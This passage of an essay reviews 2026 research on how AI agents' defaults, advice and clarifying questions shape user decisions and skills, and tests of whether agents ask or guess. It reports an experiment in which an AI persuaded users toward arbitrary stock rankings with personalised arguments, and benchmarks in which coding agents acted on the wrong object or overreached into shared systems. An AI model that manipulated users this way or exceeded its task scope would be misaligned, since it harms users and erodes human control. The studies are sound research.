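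Half the participants also saw a short paragraph explaining the portfolio. About 41 percent of the difference passed through with the explanation and 32 percent without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The study could have missed a moderate effect, but it gives no good reason to expect a short explanation to make users more critical or more compliant.

Following the advice changed how much risk people took but made no detectable difference to the return they could expect for that risk. The researchers put the same request to each model 100 times and used its most common answer, which one model gave 32 times and the other 16. Two users who each ask an agent the same question once could therefore get rather different portfolios.

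Some participants resisted the AI's recommendation for poor reasons. After the task, 27 percent said that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3 percent. Those who were wrong about this moved about 14 percent of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26 percent for everyone else. They were asked after they had decided, so some of them may have been justifying their choice.

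The recommendations came from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which were leading models in spring 2024, and people may give more weight to advice from current models. For questions about defaults, a more serious limitation is that participants chose for themselves before seeing the advice. They already had a position of their own, and the screen showed it next to the AI's. The boxes for the final allocation started at zero, so participants had to type in either portfolio to keep it. When an agent has already entered an investment choice on a form, the user may never have formed her own view, and she accepts the agent's choice by doing nothing.

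### Arguments fitted to the person

An agent that has read a user's email can also explain its suggestions by relating them to the user's life. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested whether such explanations change decisions when the recommendation and the evidence stay the same. The 240 participants, all US residents who had invested in the stock market, ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI running on GPT-5.4, and ranked them again.

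The AI argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the researchers assigned in advance, regardless of the companies' merits or the participant's opinion. For half the participants, the AI tied every argument to a fact about them, such as their job, age, household or income. Separately, for half of all participants, it matched its conversational style to their personality.

When the AI tied its arguments to participants' circumstances, 59.2 percent of them changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent of the other participants. They also moved further toward the AI's ranking. Better advice can't explain the additional movement, because the rankings assigned to the AI were arbitrary. Matching the style of conversation had no reliable effect.

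Seven ratings of the AI, including how trustworthy, intelligent and correct participants thought it was, showed no detectable change. But participants did sense the influence, rating it 5.20 on a seven-point scale when the arguments were personal and 4.46 when they weren't. As in the disclosure experiments, noticing the influence didn't cancel it, even though the AI's instructions required it to remind participants from time to time that the decision was theirs.

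People who disagreed with the AI were also swayed by it. Those whose first ranking was furthest from the AI's changed their rankings the most, partly because they had more room to move, even though they rated its advice as less correct.

This AI was built to persuade and followed a six-step sequence of arguments, and participants had to send at least five messages before they could rank the companies again. They weren't making real investments, and personal arguments didn't detectably change their stated likelihood of investing in each company, so the change of mind may have been shallow. Even so, the result complicates the advice that agents should explain their defaults, because mentioning a user's high-interest debt may make her more willing to accept 5 percent, whether or not the debt is a good reason for that figure.

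A developer who checks only whether users like and trust an agent would probably miss this kind of influence. The researchers recommend tracking changes in users' decisions alongside their ratings.

### Whether the AI comes first

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied whether people saw an AI's view before or after other people's. The study showed 278 US participants four Amazon products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants read each product's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order. After each step, they rated the product and said how likely they were to buy it for a friend. The researchers edited the summaries so that each had a positive and a negative version covering the same features.

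Reading an AI summary before a product's customer reviews moved people's ratings in the summary's direction by about 0.9 of a point on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.4 when the summary came after the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position and could overturn an impression the summary had created. Negative summaries influenced people more than positive ones.

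Participants also ranked the summary, the reviews and the product description by how helpful each had been. They ranked the summary above the reviews in about 16 percent of cases, but it had influenced their judgment more than the reviews did in 27 to 28 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much the summaries affect them. Helpfulness rankings are an imperfect measure of this, because a person can find a summary unhelpful and still know that it influenced her. The edited summaries were also more one-sided than Amazon's usually are, and participants weren't spending their own money.

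The result still suggests that when a user's own view matters, as it does for her contribution rate, the agent should ask for it before showing its own figure. The order hardly matters for the statement format, which she probably doesn't care much about.

### From a suggestion to an action already taken

In all three AI experiments, participants had to give the final answer themselves, whereas an agent that makes an assumption can proceed without an answer from its user.

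| Situation | What the person has done before seeing the AI's choice | What happens if she then does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Pension portfolios (Choi and colleagues) | Chosen her own portfolio | She can't complete the task |
| Stock rankings (Rahman and colleagues) | Made her own ranking | She can't complete the task |
| Product summaries (Wang and colleagues) | Rated the product from its description, and in half the cases also from reviews | She gives no further rating |
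| An agent's stated assumption | Often nothing | The agent's choice stands |
| An agent's silent assumption | Often nothing, and she may never see it | The agent's choice stands |

The AI experiments therefore mainly measure the second cause of stickiness, people's tendency to follow advice. Accepting the AI's answer saved participants little or no effort, and their starting point was their own earlier judgment. When an agent has filled in and submitted a form, all three causes favor its choice. Changing the choice takes effort, the user may assume the agent had a good reason for it, and she may see every alternative as a departure from it.

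For this reason, people probably keep an agent's completed choices more often than they follow its suggestions. We can't tell from the experiments how much more often, because the 37 percent figure is for a difference between portfolios and the 40-point figure is for a rise in enrollment. The reverse could be true in some cases, since several minutes of personal argument may influence a user more than a preset number she barely glances at.

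None of these studies compared asking a question, stating an assumption and assuming silently with the same users. An experiment could do this by first giving several hundred people plenty of time to work out their preferences for about 30 fields on realistic forms, without any suggestions. Some weeks later, an agent would fill in the forms for them. It would be randomly assigned, for each field, to ask a clarifying question, state its assumption or assume silently. The researchers would make a known share of its guesses wrong, and participants could open the finished forms and correct anything.

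Comparing the final forms with people's original answers would provide measured values to replace the invented ones in the cost formula. It would show how many wrong guesses people leave uncorrected when the agent states them and when it doesn't, how often people answer carelessly, and how much time each arrangement takes. A fourth condition, in which the agent suggests an answer and waits for approval, would separate the effect of advice from the effect of a choice already made.

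Using the same people for every condition could make silent assumptions look safer than they are for users who have no reason to check. Someone who reads several notes about what the agent assumed may start looking for other assumptions. The researchers could measure this effect by adding a separate group for whom the agent makes every assumption silently.

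## Evidence on whether deciding for people makes them passive

The experiments on defaults and AI advice mostly measured one decision at a time. But an agent might settle details for the same person for years, and critics such as McCord worry that this will make people passive, giving them a lasting tendency to accept whatever others choose for them. That worry combines four claims, any of which could be true without the others.

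- **People check less.** The new employee stops reading the agent's notes about what it assumed.
- **People lose skills or never gain them.** She can't work out a contribution rate by herself when she changes jobs.
- **People stop forming preferences of their own.** When a colleague asks how much she wants to save, she has no view beyond the agent's figure.
- **People come to want less say.** She tells the agent to stop asking her about money.

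Not all of these changes are bad. Checking less makes sense if the agent is nearly always right, and people who want less say may be reasonably choosing to leave decisions to the agent. The claims also need different evidence. Researchers can see in one session whether people check an answer, but they would have to follow the same people over time to find out whether their preferences have faded.

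### Mill's argument and a reply

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), gives the classic argument that people need to make their own choices. He was writing about custom. He accepts that customs are some evidence of what other people have learned, but gives three reasons not to follow them automatically. Other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misread it. Their conclusions may be right in general but wrong for this person. And even a good custom that suits him gives him no practice in choosing:

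1. People exercise judgment, perception and moral preference only when they make a choice.
2. These powers, like muscles, improve only with use.
3. Someone who does a thing merely because it is the custom makes no choice.
4. Following custom therefore does nothing to develop his judgment, even when the custom is good.

An agent that knows a user well can largely answer Mill's first two reasons, but not the third, because even if it picks exactly the right contribution rate for her, she gets no practice at choosing. Mill also predicts that people who only ever ask what is usual for someone in their position will lose their own preferences and end up with "no nature to follow."

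Sunstein gives the usual reply, that delegating dull decisions leaves people more time to think about the ones they care about. Mill's argument is compatible with this. He says it would be absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before, and he mainly criticizes the person who lets the world choose his "plan of life", a much larger choice than the format of a pension statement. He also says that people exercise their judgment in proportion to how much of their conduct they decide for themselves. On that view, an employee who delegates one form loses little, but her loss becomes large if she delegates most of her decisions.

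Some skills may also not be worth keeping. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The paper argues that losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needs it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to her, or act on her values.

The reply to Mill depends on two assumptions that could be false: that people spend the attention they save on more important decisions, and that they can make those decisions well without having practiced on smaller ones.

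### Whether people check less

*Good Nudge Lullaby* (de Haan and Linde, 2018) tested whether good defaults make people follow later defaults too readily. Participants repeatedly chose among six options in a task that made the best one hard to identify. At first, the default was always the best option for one group and random for the other. According to *Default options can lead to poorer choices* (2017), a summary from de Haan's university, NHH, the good defaults became random after 25 rounds. Participants soon noticed, and many stopped choosing the default, but the group used to good defaults still made worse choices than the other group.

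This is only a laboratory game, but it comes closer than most studies to measuring passivity because it shows past defaults affecting later choices. Some of the difference may come from skill, since the group with random defaults had more reason to practice choosing during the first 25 rounds. Either way, the result suggests that if an agent fills in a hundred forms correctly and then gets a kind of form it handles badly, its users may be slow to adjust.

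*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) examined how carefully students check AI suggestions. Students in a US data science course wrote a short proposal, and GPT-4.1 then offered each student eight revisions, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented theory with fake references, and another recommended irrelevant data. An on-screen note warned that AI content can include mistakes.

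The researchers randomly assigned students to three groups. The batch group could accept all, some or none of the suggestions, as in many commercial writing tools. A second group had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and a third also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Batch | Separate decisions | Separate decisions with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 62 | 65 | 64 |
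| Accepted all eight suggestions | 32% | 31% | 16% |
| Average acceptance of flawed suggestions | No usable data | 65% | 41% |
| Average acceptance of sound suggestions | No usable data | 81% | 86% |

Students who had to give reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions but no fewer sound ones, so the requirement seems to have made them more discerning, not just more suspicious. The share of students who accepted every suggestion also dropped from 31 to 16 percent, but this difference was just short of statistical significance.

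Because of a configuration error, students in the batch group who chose to accept some suggestions could select only one. Their first choice among all, none and some is still valid, but their later selections are not, so the experiment can't show whether separate decisions helped students tell sound suggestions from flawed ones.

Many of the written reasons explained little. Students justified accepting flawed suggestions with phrases such as "it's reasonable", and some gave the same reason for every flawed suggestion they rejected. Only 14 of those who rejected the invented theory mentioned a factual problem with it. Another 18 rejected it only because it contradicted their hypothesis or seemed irrelevant, so they might have accepted a fabrication that supported their argument.

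The 65 percent figure doesn't estimate how often people accept bad suggestions in everyday use, because half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce, and the activity was ungraded. The experiment covered a single occasion, so it shows that many students checked little, but not that using AI had made them check less than they used to.

### Whether people still say "I don't know"

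Checking also includes recognizing when you don't know enough to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each person was asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI, Step 3.5 Flash, whose answers were almost always wrong because the researchers had picked questions it tended to get wrong.

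In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, compared with 6 percent for those who could consult it. In later experiments, participants in the paid groups earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining, so answering made financial sense only if they were more than 50 percent sure. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

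| | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI on request, accuracy unpaid | 32% | 2% |
| AI on request, accuracy paid | 41% | 8% |
| AI shown automatically, accuracy unpaid | 35% | 1% |
| AI shown automatically, accuracy paid | 39% | 7% |

Payment made people somewhat more careful. When advice was available on request, paid participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants, and their share of correct answers was higher, at 16 percent instead of 11. But people with AI still declined to answer far less often than people without it. When the advice appeared automatically, paid participants answered 14 percent of questions correctly and declined 7 percent, which works out to an average loss of about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for participants without AI.

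Access to AI also made people more confident. In the experiment that measured this, average confidence among unpaid participants was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it, although those with AI gave fewer correct answers.

Marcoccia and colleagues go too far in arguing that wrong advice rules out sensible delegation as an explanation. Participants may have had good reason to expect an AI to know about films, and three newer models that the researchers checked often got most of the questions right. The study doesn't show whether people become just as reluctant to say "I don't know" when the advice is usually correct, or whether that reluctance lasts once the AI is gone.

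"I don't know" is a useful answer for an agent. If the agent asks the new employee how much she wants to save and she doesn't know, it can explain the employer match or suggest that she talk to her partner. If it shows her 5 percent along with the question, she may simply agree, and the agent won't learn that she was unsure.

### Whether people lose skills or never gain them

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. All could search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use a GPT-4o chat assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

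The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of a possible 27. The paper reports this as 17 percent, though it is closer to 15 percent of the available points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the AI group had run into fewer errors. The median participant encountered one error with AI and three without it.

The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some of its members spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. This is a problem for the reply to Mill, since delegation can't free attention for other decisions if it saves no time. But all 26 people with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

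Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
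| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The two people with the best scores had delegated the coding and then asked questions to understand the result. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the high scorers may just have been more curious or more able. If that pattern held up in a larger experiment, users who wanted to learn could let an agent do the work and still know something about it.

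The study lasted about an hour, and participants didn't need to know Trio for their jobs. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because a chat user at least has to work out what to ask.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested a skill that people already had. In one experiment, 585 adults worked on fraction problems, some with a GPT-5 assistant, and then everyone tried three more without it. Those who had used AI got 71 percent of the last three right, compared with 77 percent for the others. An earlier experiment found a larger gap, 57 percent compared with 74 percent, but weak participants in the AI group could pass its screening by submitting the AI's answers, so more of them probably stayed in that group.

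In the earlier experiment, people who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems than those who hadn't, 20 percent compared with 11. In the larger experiment, the figures were 10 and 7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, so these results probably reflect missed practice or lower motivation more than lost skill.

How people used the assistant also seems to matter. In the larger experiment, 61 percent of those with AI said they used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had AI. But people again chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed in other ways that affected their scores.

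Other evidence suggests that the design of the help matters. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students with a carefully designed AI tutor, which left the reasoning steps to them, learned more in less time than students in an active-learning class. The paper also reports that medical educators use "never-skilling" to describe what happens when trainees rely on AI from the start and so never develop a skill.

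Similarly, an employee who has an agent fill in her first benefits forms may never learn how an employer match works, though filling them in herself wouldn't necessarily have taught her either.

It is too early to say how much any of this affects people in general. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) points out that usage records show what people do with AI but not whether they could do it alone. Experiments measure independent ability, but only in narrow settings. Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to separate tests of what they can do.

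### Whether people stop forming preferences or want less say

The evidence for these two claims is more indirect. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, using Claude models to rate each conversation's potential to disempower the user. They looked for three things:

- **Reality distortion:** the AI could lead the user to believe something false, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory.
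- **Value judgment distortion:** the user hands moral judgments to the AI, for example by asking whether she is a good person. This bears on whether people stop forming their own preferences.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values, such as what to say to a partner. This bears on whether people want less say.

Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for action distortion appeared in about one in 6,000, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. Moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 percent) and health (about 5 percent) than in those about software (less than 1 percent).

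The ratings mostly measure the risk of harm rather than actual harm. In 0.018 percent of conversations, users showed signs of having acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that the AI wrote for them and regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs for value judgments, but someone who gradually adopts an AI's values might never notice, and even someone who did might not return to the chat to report it.

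The rating scheme would class most form-filling as no risk, because it puts help with low-stakes or technical tasks in its lowest category. Choosing who inherits is closer to the personal decisions that worried the researchers.

They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and the share of such conversations rose over the year. This fits the claim that people come to want less say, but there are other explanations. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more comfortable discussing personal problems. People who like handing over decisions may have liked it before they used AI. Users also gave lower ratings than average to conversations with signs that they had acted against their values,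 so they didn't welcome every result of deferring.

Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether a person's preferences weakened or whether she handed over more decisions over time.

### How long the effects last

Passivity is a lasting tendency, and most of this evidence covers very short periods.

| Claim | Studies that bear on it | Period they cover |
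|---|---|---|
| People check less | De Haan and Linde; Tao and colleagues; Marcoccia and colleagues | One session |
| People lose skills or never gain them | Shen and Tamkin; Liu and colleagues | About 15 minutes to an hour |
| People stop forming preferences | Sharma and colleagues, indirectly | Single conversations |
| People come to want less say | Sharma and colleagues, indirectly | Single conversations, plus a year of ratings from a changing group of users |

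Liu and colleagues cite some longer-term evidence on skill, a 2025 study by Barcaui in which undergraduates still performed worse some time after AI-assisted coursework.

Pension records cover much longer periods, but the evidence from them is mixed. Many automatically enrolled employees later changed their contribution rates, but some UK workers who changed jobs may have been waiting for the new employer to enroll them. An agent could have a larger effect than an employer because it makes decisions in many more parts of a person's life.

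### Whether asking is a remedy

If people become passive because others decide for them, one remedy is to ask them more often. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, a review of 61 studies, concludes that making people choose can reduce both the welfare losses and the threat to autonomy that defaults may cause.

Among students who made each decision separately, 31 percent accepted everything, compared with 32 percent in the batch group. Tao and colleagues had expected separate decisions to make students more careful. The groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a difference of 15 percentage points, but it provides no evidence that extra clicks make people more careful. Users may likewise fall into the habit of accepting all of an agent's permission prompts.

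The students' acceptance rates show how careless answers could affect the cost formula. In the earlier example, the agent had a 30 percent chance of guessing the wrong mailing address, and a silent assumption cost $4.92 on average. Suppose the agent instead suggests an address and waits for approval, and the user accepts 65 percent of its wrong suggestions but corrects the rest. Asking is then better than guessing silently only if the question costs her less than about $1.72. If she has to give a reason and accepts only 41 percent of the wrong suggestions, the limit rises to about $2.90. But giving reasons also takes longer. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was about two minutes without reasons and five minutes with them.

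People probably know their own address better than these students knew learning theory, so the real figures would differ.

Mill's argument is another reason to doubt that asking is enough. Someone who approves a figure because the agent suggested it gets no more practice in choosing than someone who follows a custom because it is customary. A question develops a user's judgment only if she weighs the options, and nobody will do that for all 60 fields in a packet of benefits forms.

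An agent could therefore save its demanding questions for the few fields where the user's judgment matters. For the contribution rate, it could ask her for a figure and a short reason, and treat "I don't know" as a normal answer. Tao and colleagues warn that having to give reasons may mostly benefit people who already know enough to spot a mistake. A new employee who has never heard of an employer match can't take it into account, however carefully she thinks, so the agent would have to explain the match before asking her to choose.

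## Tests of whether agents ask, state an assumption or guess

An agent must be able to tell which fields matter before it can save its questions for them. It has to notice that the contribution rate is missing, judge how likely its own guess is to be wrong, and ask something the user can answer. In 2026 several research groups tested these abilities, mostly on software and office tasks, where they could check the results against known answers.

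### How researchers build a test

Most of these tests start with a complete request, so the researchers know what the user wanted. They remove a detail or make it vague, give the agent the changed request, and compare its actions with the original request. On the benefits forms, the complete request might be "enter 6 percent as my contribution rate". A vague version would ask for "a sensible rate", and another version would omit the rate. An agent that entered 5 percent in either case would have guessed wrong.

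Removing a detail from a request doesn't always leave a gap, because the agent may find the information elsewhere or the shorter request may still be complete. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to find all users aged 18 to 34. Without the ages, it becomes a request for all users, and an agent that returns everyone has followed its instructions. The researchers therefore ran agents several times on each shortened request. They called a missing detail critical if every run failed, divergent if results varied and some runs succeeded, and benign if every run succeeded. They discarded requests that had turned into new tasks and kept 285 incomplete requests based on three existing collections of agent tasks.

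A good test also includes requests with nothing important missing. Without them, an agent could do well by asking about everything.

### Acting on the wrong object

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built a test called UnderspecBench from 69 families of maintenance tasks that software teams do, such as deleting old branches of code or silencing alerts. They wrote 32 versions of each, 2,208 prompts in total. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the intended action, how precisely they identified the object to act on, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared or live system. A vague prompt might refer to "the old one" when several objects fit.

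Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, runs its commands and manages the exchange with the user. Permission prompts were off. After each run, a program checked whether the agent had changed the wrong object or gone further than the task required. The researchers count either as crossing a boundary.

Between 27.0 and 46.3 percent of all runs crossed a boundary. The paper's abstract reports a higher range, 55.8 to 67.8 percent, which covers only the runs in which the agent acted.

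| Harness and model | Agent acted | Crossed a boundary, share of runs with action | Crossed a boundary, share of all runs | Agent asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 58.5% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 56.0% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 55.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 55.8% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
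| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 67.8% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

Claude Code with Haiku and OpenCode with DeepSeek crossed a boundary in the same share of the runs where they acted. But OpenCode with DeepSeek acted far more often and almost never asked, so it crossed a boundary in many more of its runs overall. It also completed the task correctly in 36.8 percent of all its runs, more than any other combination.

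Neither percentage predicts how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because only one of the 32 versions of each task was fully explicit. When the prompt named the exact object, 67.9 percent of the runs in which the agent acted were entirely correct, compared with 8.6 percent at the vaguest level. The same agents would have averaged much better on a test with fewer vague prompts.

More worryingly, higher stakes barely changed how often the agents acted. Under the cost model, an agent should ask more readily when an error would do more harm, but these agents acted in 65.5 percent of runs when the prompt described a contained setting and in 64.0 percent when it described a shared or live one. Outright refusals rose only from 0.5 to 1.0 percent. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing object gives the agent a specific question to ask, such as which branch the user means, while a warning sign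 doesn't point to any missing fact. They also note that the test had only two levels of potential damage. Only the wording differed between them, and the test system stayed the same, so an agent that looked around may have seen no further sign of danger.

Agents overreached most on tasks that involved shared controls, such as traffic routing or alert settings. They went further than necessary in 59.8 and 77.2 percent of runs on the two groups of such tasks, and in at most 37.6 percent on each of the other seven. An agent filling in benefits forms could make a similar mistake if a user wanted only her pension statements sent to a new address and the agent changed her address in the company's main personnel record.

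Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and newer ones may behave differently. The test accepts only one correct action per task, so it may penalize a reasonable alternative.

### Noticing a gap and stating an assumption

An agent can state an assumption only if it notices that it is making one. Wen and colleagues tested this with research agents by leaving out the kinds of detail that their three junior researchers had tended to omit. Their test, Underspec-DR, alters questions from three existing collections. One version removes limits such as a time period or place, another replaces technical terms with general ones ("non-aspirin NSAIDs" became "pain relievers" in one question), and a third drops what the user said about the kind of answer they wanted. A fourth version combines all the changes that apply to the question.

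Three agents answered the complete and incomplete questions, and another model scored every answer against the complete question. Removing a single limit or technical term lowered the score for many questions, while removing a stated preference usually had less effect. Citations supported the agents' claims about as well for incomplete questions as for complete ones. A user could therefore check every source and find no error, even if the agent had answered a different question from the one the user meant.

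When the question was incomplete, more of the agents' search terms appeared in neither the question nor anything they had retrieved. Wen and colleagues infer that the agents filled the gaps with what they had learned in training, so a user who leaves out a time period may get whichever one the model associates with the topic.

All three agents most often answered as though nothing were missing. When they noticed a gap, they usually stated an assumption and continued. In three of the four conditions, quality fell more when the agent stated an assumption than when it showed no awareness of a gap.

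Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the serious gaps, which could explain this result even if stating assumptions doesn't make answers worse. Suppose that 80 of 100 questions have a small gap that lowers the score by 5 points, the other 20 have a large gap that lowers it by 20, and the agent notices only the large ones. The runs where it states an assumption will lose 20 points on average and the runs where it misses the gap will lose 5, even if stating the assumption has no effect. To measure the effect of stating assumptions, researchers would have to give an agent the same questions repeatedly and randomly instruct it either to state its assumptions or to leave them unstated.

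The test also didn't include a user who could read a stated assumption and correct it. In the cost model, that correction is why stating an assumption helps. Still, the result suggests that stating a guess won't fix an answer when the question is missing too much.

### What agents gain by asking

Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking questions. Another language model, which had access to the original request, played the user. It answered questions about the missing details and otherwise told the agent to use its judgment. The table covers 100 incomplete requests from MCP-Atlas, one of the three collections, where agents must choose and use various software tools. A request counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

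| Model | Solved without the question tool | Solved with it | Runs in which the agent asked | Questions per run with any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 73% | 1.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 97% | 1.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 73% | 1.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 50% | 1.05 |

GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked about 1.7 questions per run and Sonnet about 0.8. None of the four models fully recovered the success rate it had with complete requests, which for Opus was 100%.

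The same model could ask often on one kind of task and rarely on another. On requests to repair code, Sonnet asked in only 11 percent of runs and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 still asked in 81 percent of runs, and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 percent. Sonnet did no better with the tool for asking questions, but it already solved 79 percent of the tasks without it.

Pu and colleagues also varied how they described the user to Sonnet. The user was either sitting with the agent and waiting for questions, working on something else but available, or a busy executive whom the agent shouldn't disturb. In 300 runs with each description, Sonnet asked 266, 241 and 124 questions, respectively. Compared with having no question tool, its average progress through the tasks rose by 25.6 percentage points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive. The gain with the executive was therefore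 about two-thirds as large, with fewer than half as many questions.

But the descriptions contained instructions as well as facts about the user's time. The first description included an instruction not to guess, while the executive's included instructions to interrupt only if the agent would otherwise get something factually wrong, and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. So the experiment can't show whether an agent asks less merely because it knows the user is busy. Users can still change how often an agent asks by adding a sentence or two, which is a simple substitute for the adjustable thresholds in Horvitz's LookOut.

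### The model and the software around it

Huang and colleagues' AM-Bench tested five models in each of four harnesses, with 20,160 runs in total. When requests were incomplete, agents in the NullClaw harness asked a question in 26.6 percent of runs on average, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three. Average question rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, mostly because of NullClaw.

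UnderspecBench also found that the harness had a large effect on one model. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs in the Codex harness but only 10.5 percent in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after producing a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as a distinct action. In their study, models differed even more than harnesses, since Haiku asked often in both of its harnesses and DeepSeek hardly asked at all. Each study tested too few combinations to show which usually matters more, but a developer may be able to get an agent to ask more often without changing its model.

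In AM-Bench, nobody answered the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues estimated how the agents would have done with answers. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they replaced the result with the same system's average result on the complete request. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every question would get the agent all the missing information.

Even so, the estimated benefit depended on what the request lacked. When the goal was missing, the share of runs that finished the task and followed the user's rules rose from 12.5 to 36.6 percent. When the rules were missing, it rose from zero to 3.2 percent, because agents rarely asked about rules that nobody had mentioned and could finish the work without them. On the benefits forms, an agent has to choose a number for the contribution rate, but it can tick the data-sharing box without considering whether it has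 permission.

When agents got no answers, missing goals did more damage than ambiguous ones, but the estimates reversed this order because agents asked more productive questions about missing goals. *LHAW* similarly found that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while deleting the detail could make the gap easier to notice. A user who types "a sensible rate" may therefore be less likely to get a question than one who doesn't mention the rate.

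### Recognizing a gap without asking about it

An agent that doesn't ask may still have noticed the gap. Su and Cardie (2026), whom Wen and colleagues cite, state in the subtitle of *Knowing but not showing* that language models recognize ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions. The research agents that stated an assumption and continued fit this description, since they had identified the gap and could have asked about it.

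One likely reason is that developers mainly train language models to answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual training gives models little guidance on when they need to ask a question or whether asking it helped.

Telling a model to ask may not make it ask about the right questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tested a small model on questions about financial tables. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one about an amount that the table gave for two different years. When the prompt required the model to ask first, it asked for clarification on every question, clear or not. When the prompt let it choose, it asked about 33 percent of the ambiguous questions and 41 percent of the clear ones. Training the model to imitate good clarifying conversations improved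 its answers, but after that training it never asked for clarification.

### Rewarding questions that reduce uncertainty

A model trained to imitate examples learns what a clarifying question looks like. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many responses and gets a numerical reward for each, so researchers can base a question's reward on what it achieves.

One measure of this is expected information gain, which is how much a question should reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. Uncertainty here means entropy:

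H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possible goal and the sum covers all of them. If the agent thinks the new employee is equally likely to want a contribution rate of 3, 5, 6 or 10 percent, its uncertainty is 2 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer. Suppose the agent asks whether she wants the full employer match, which requires at least 6 percent. Either answer leaves two possible rates, so the question gains 1 bit. If she knows her preferred rate, asking for it directly gains 2 bits. Asking whether she wants to enter a percentage or a dollar amount may tell the agent nothing about the rate.

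An agent can't list every goal a user might have, so Deng and colleagues use the user's true goal, which they know during training. They measure the probability the model assigns to a written description of that goal before and after the exchange. The reward is the average increase in the logarithm of the probability per token (a word or part of one). If every token's probability doubled from 0.2 to 0.4, for instance, the reward would be about 0.69. If the model doesn't ask, the reward is zero.

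If the simulated user reveals the goal in response to any question, the model can earn a high reward by asking a vague question such as "Can you tell me more?" Deng and colleagues therefore trained the model with a strict simulated user that gave details only when the question was specific and relevant.

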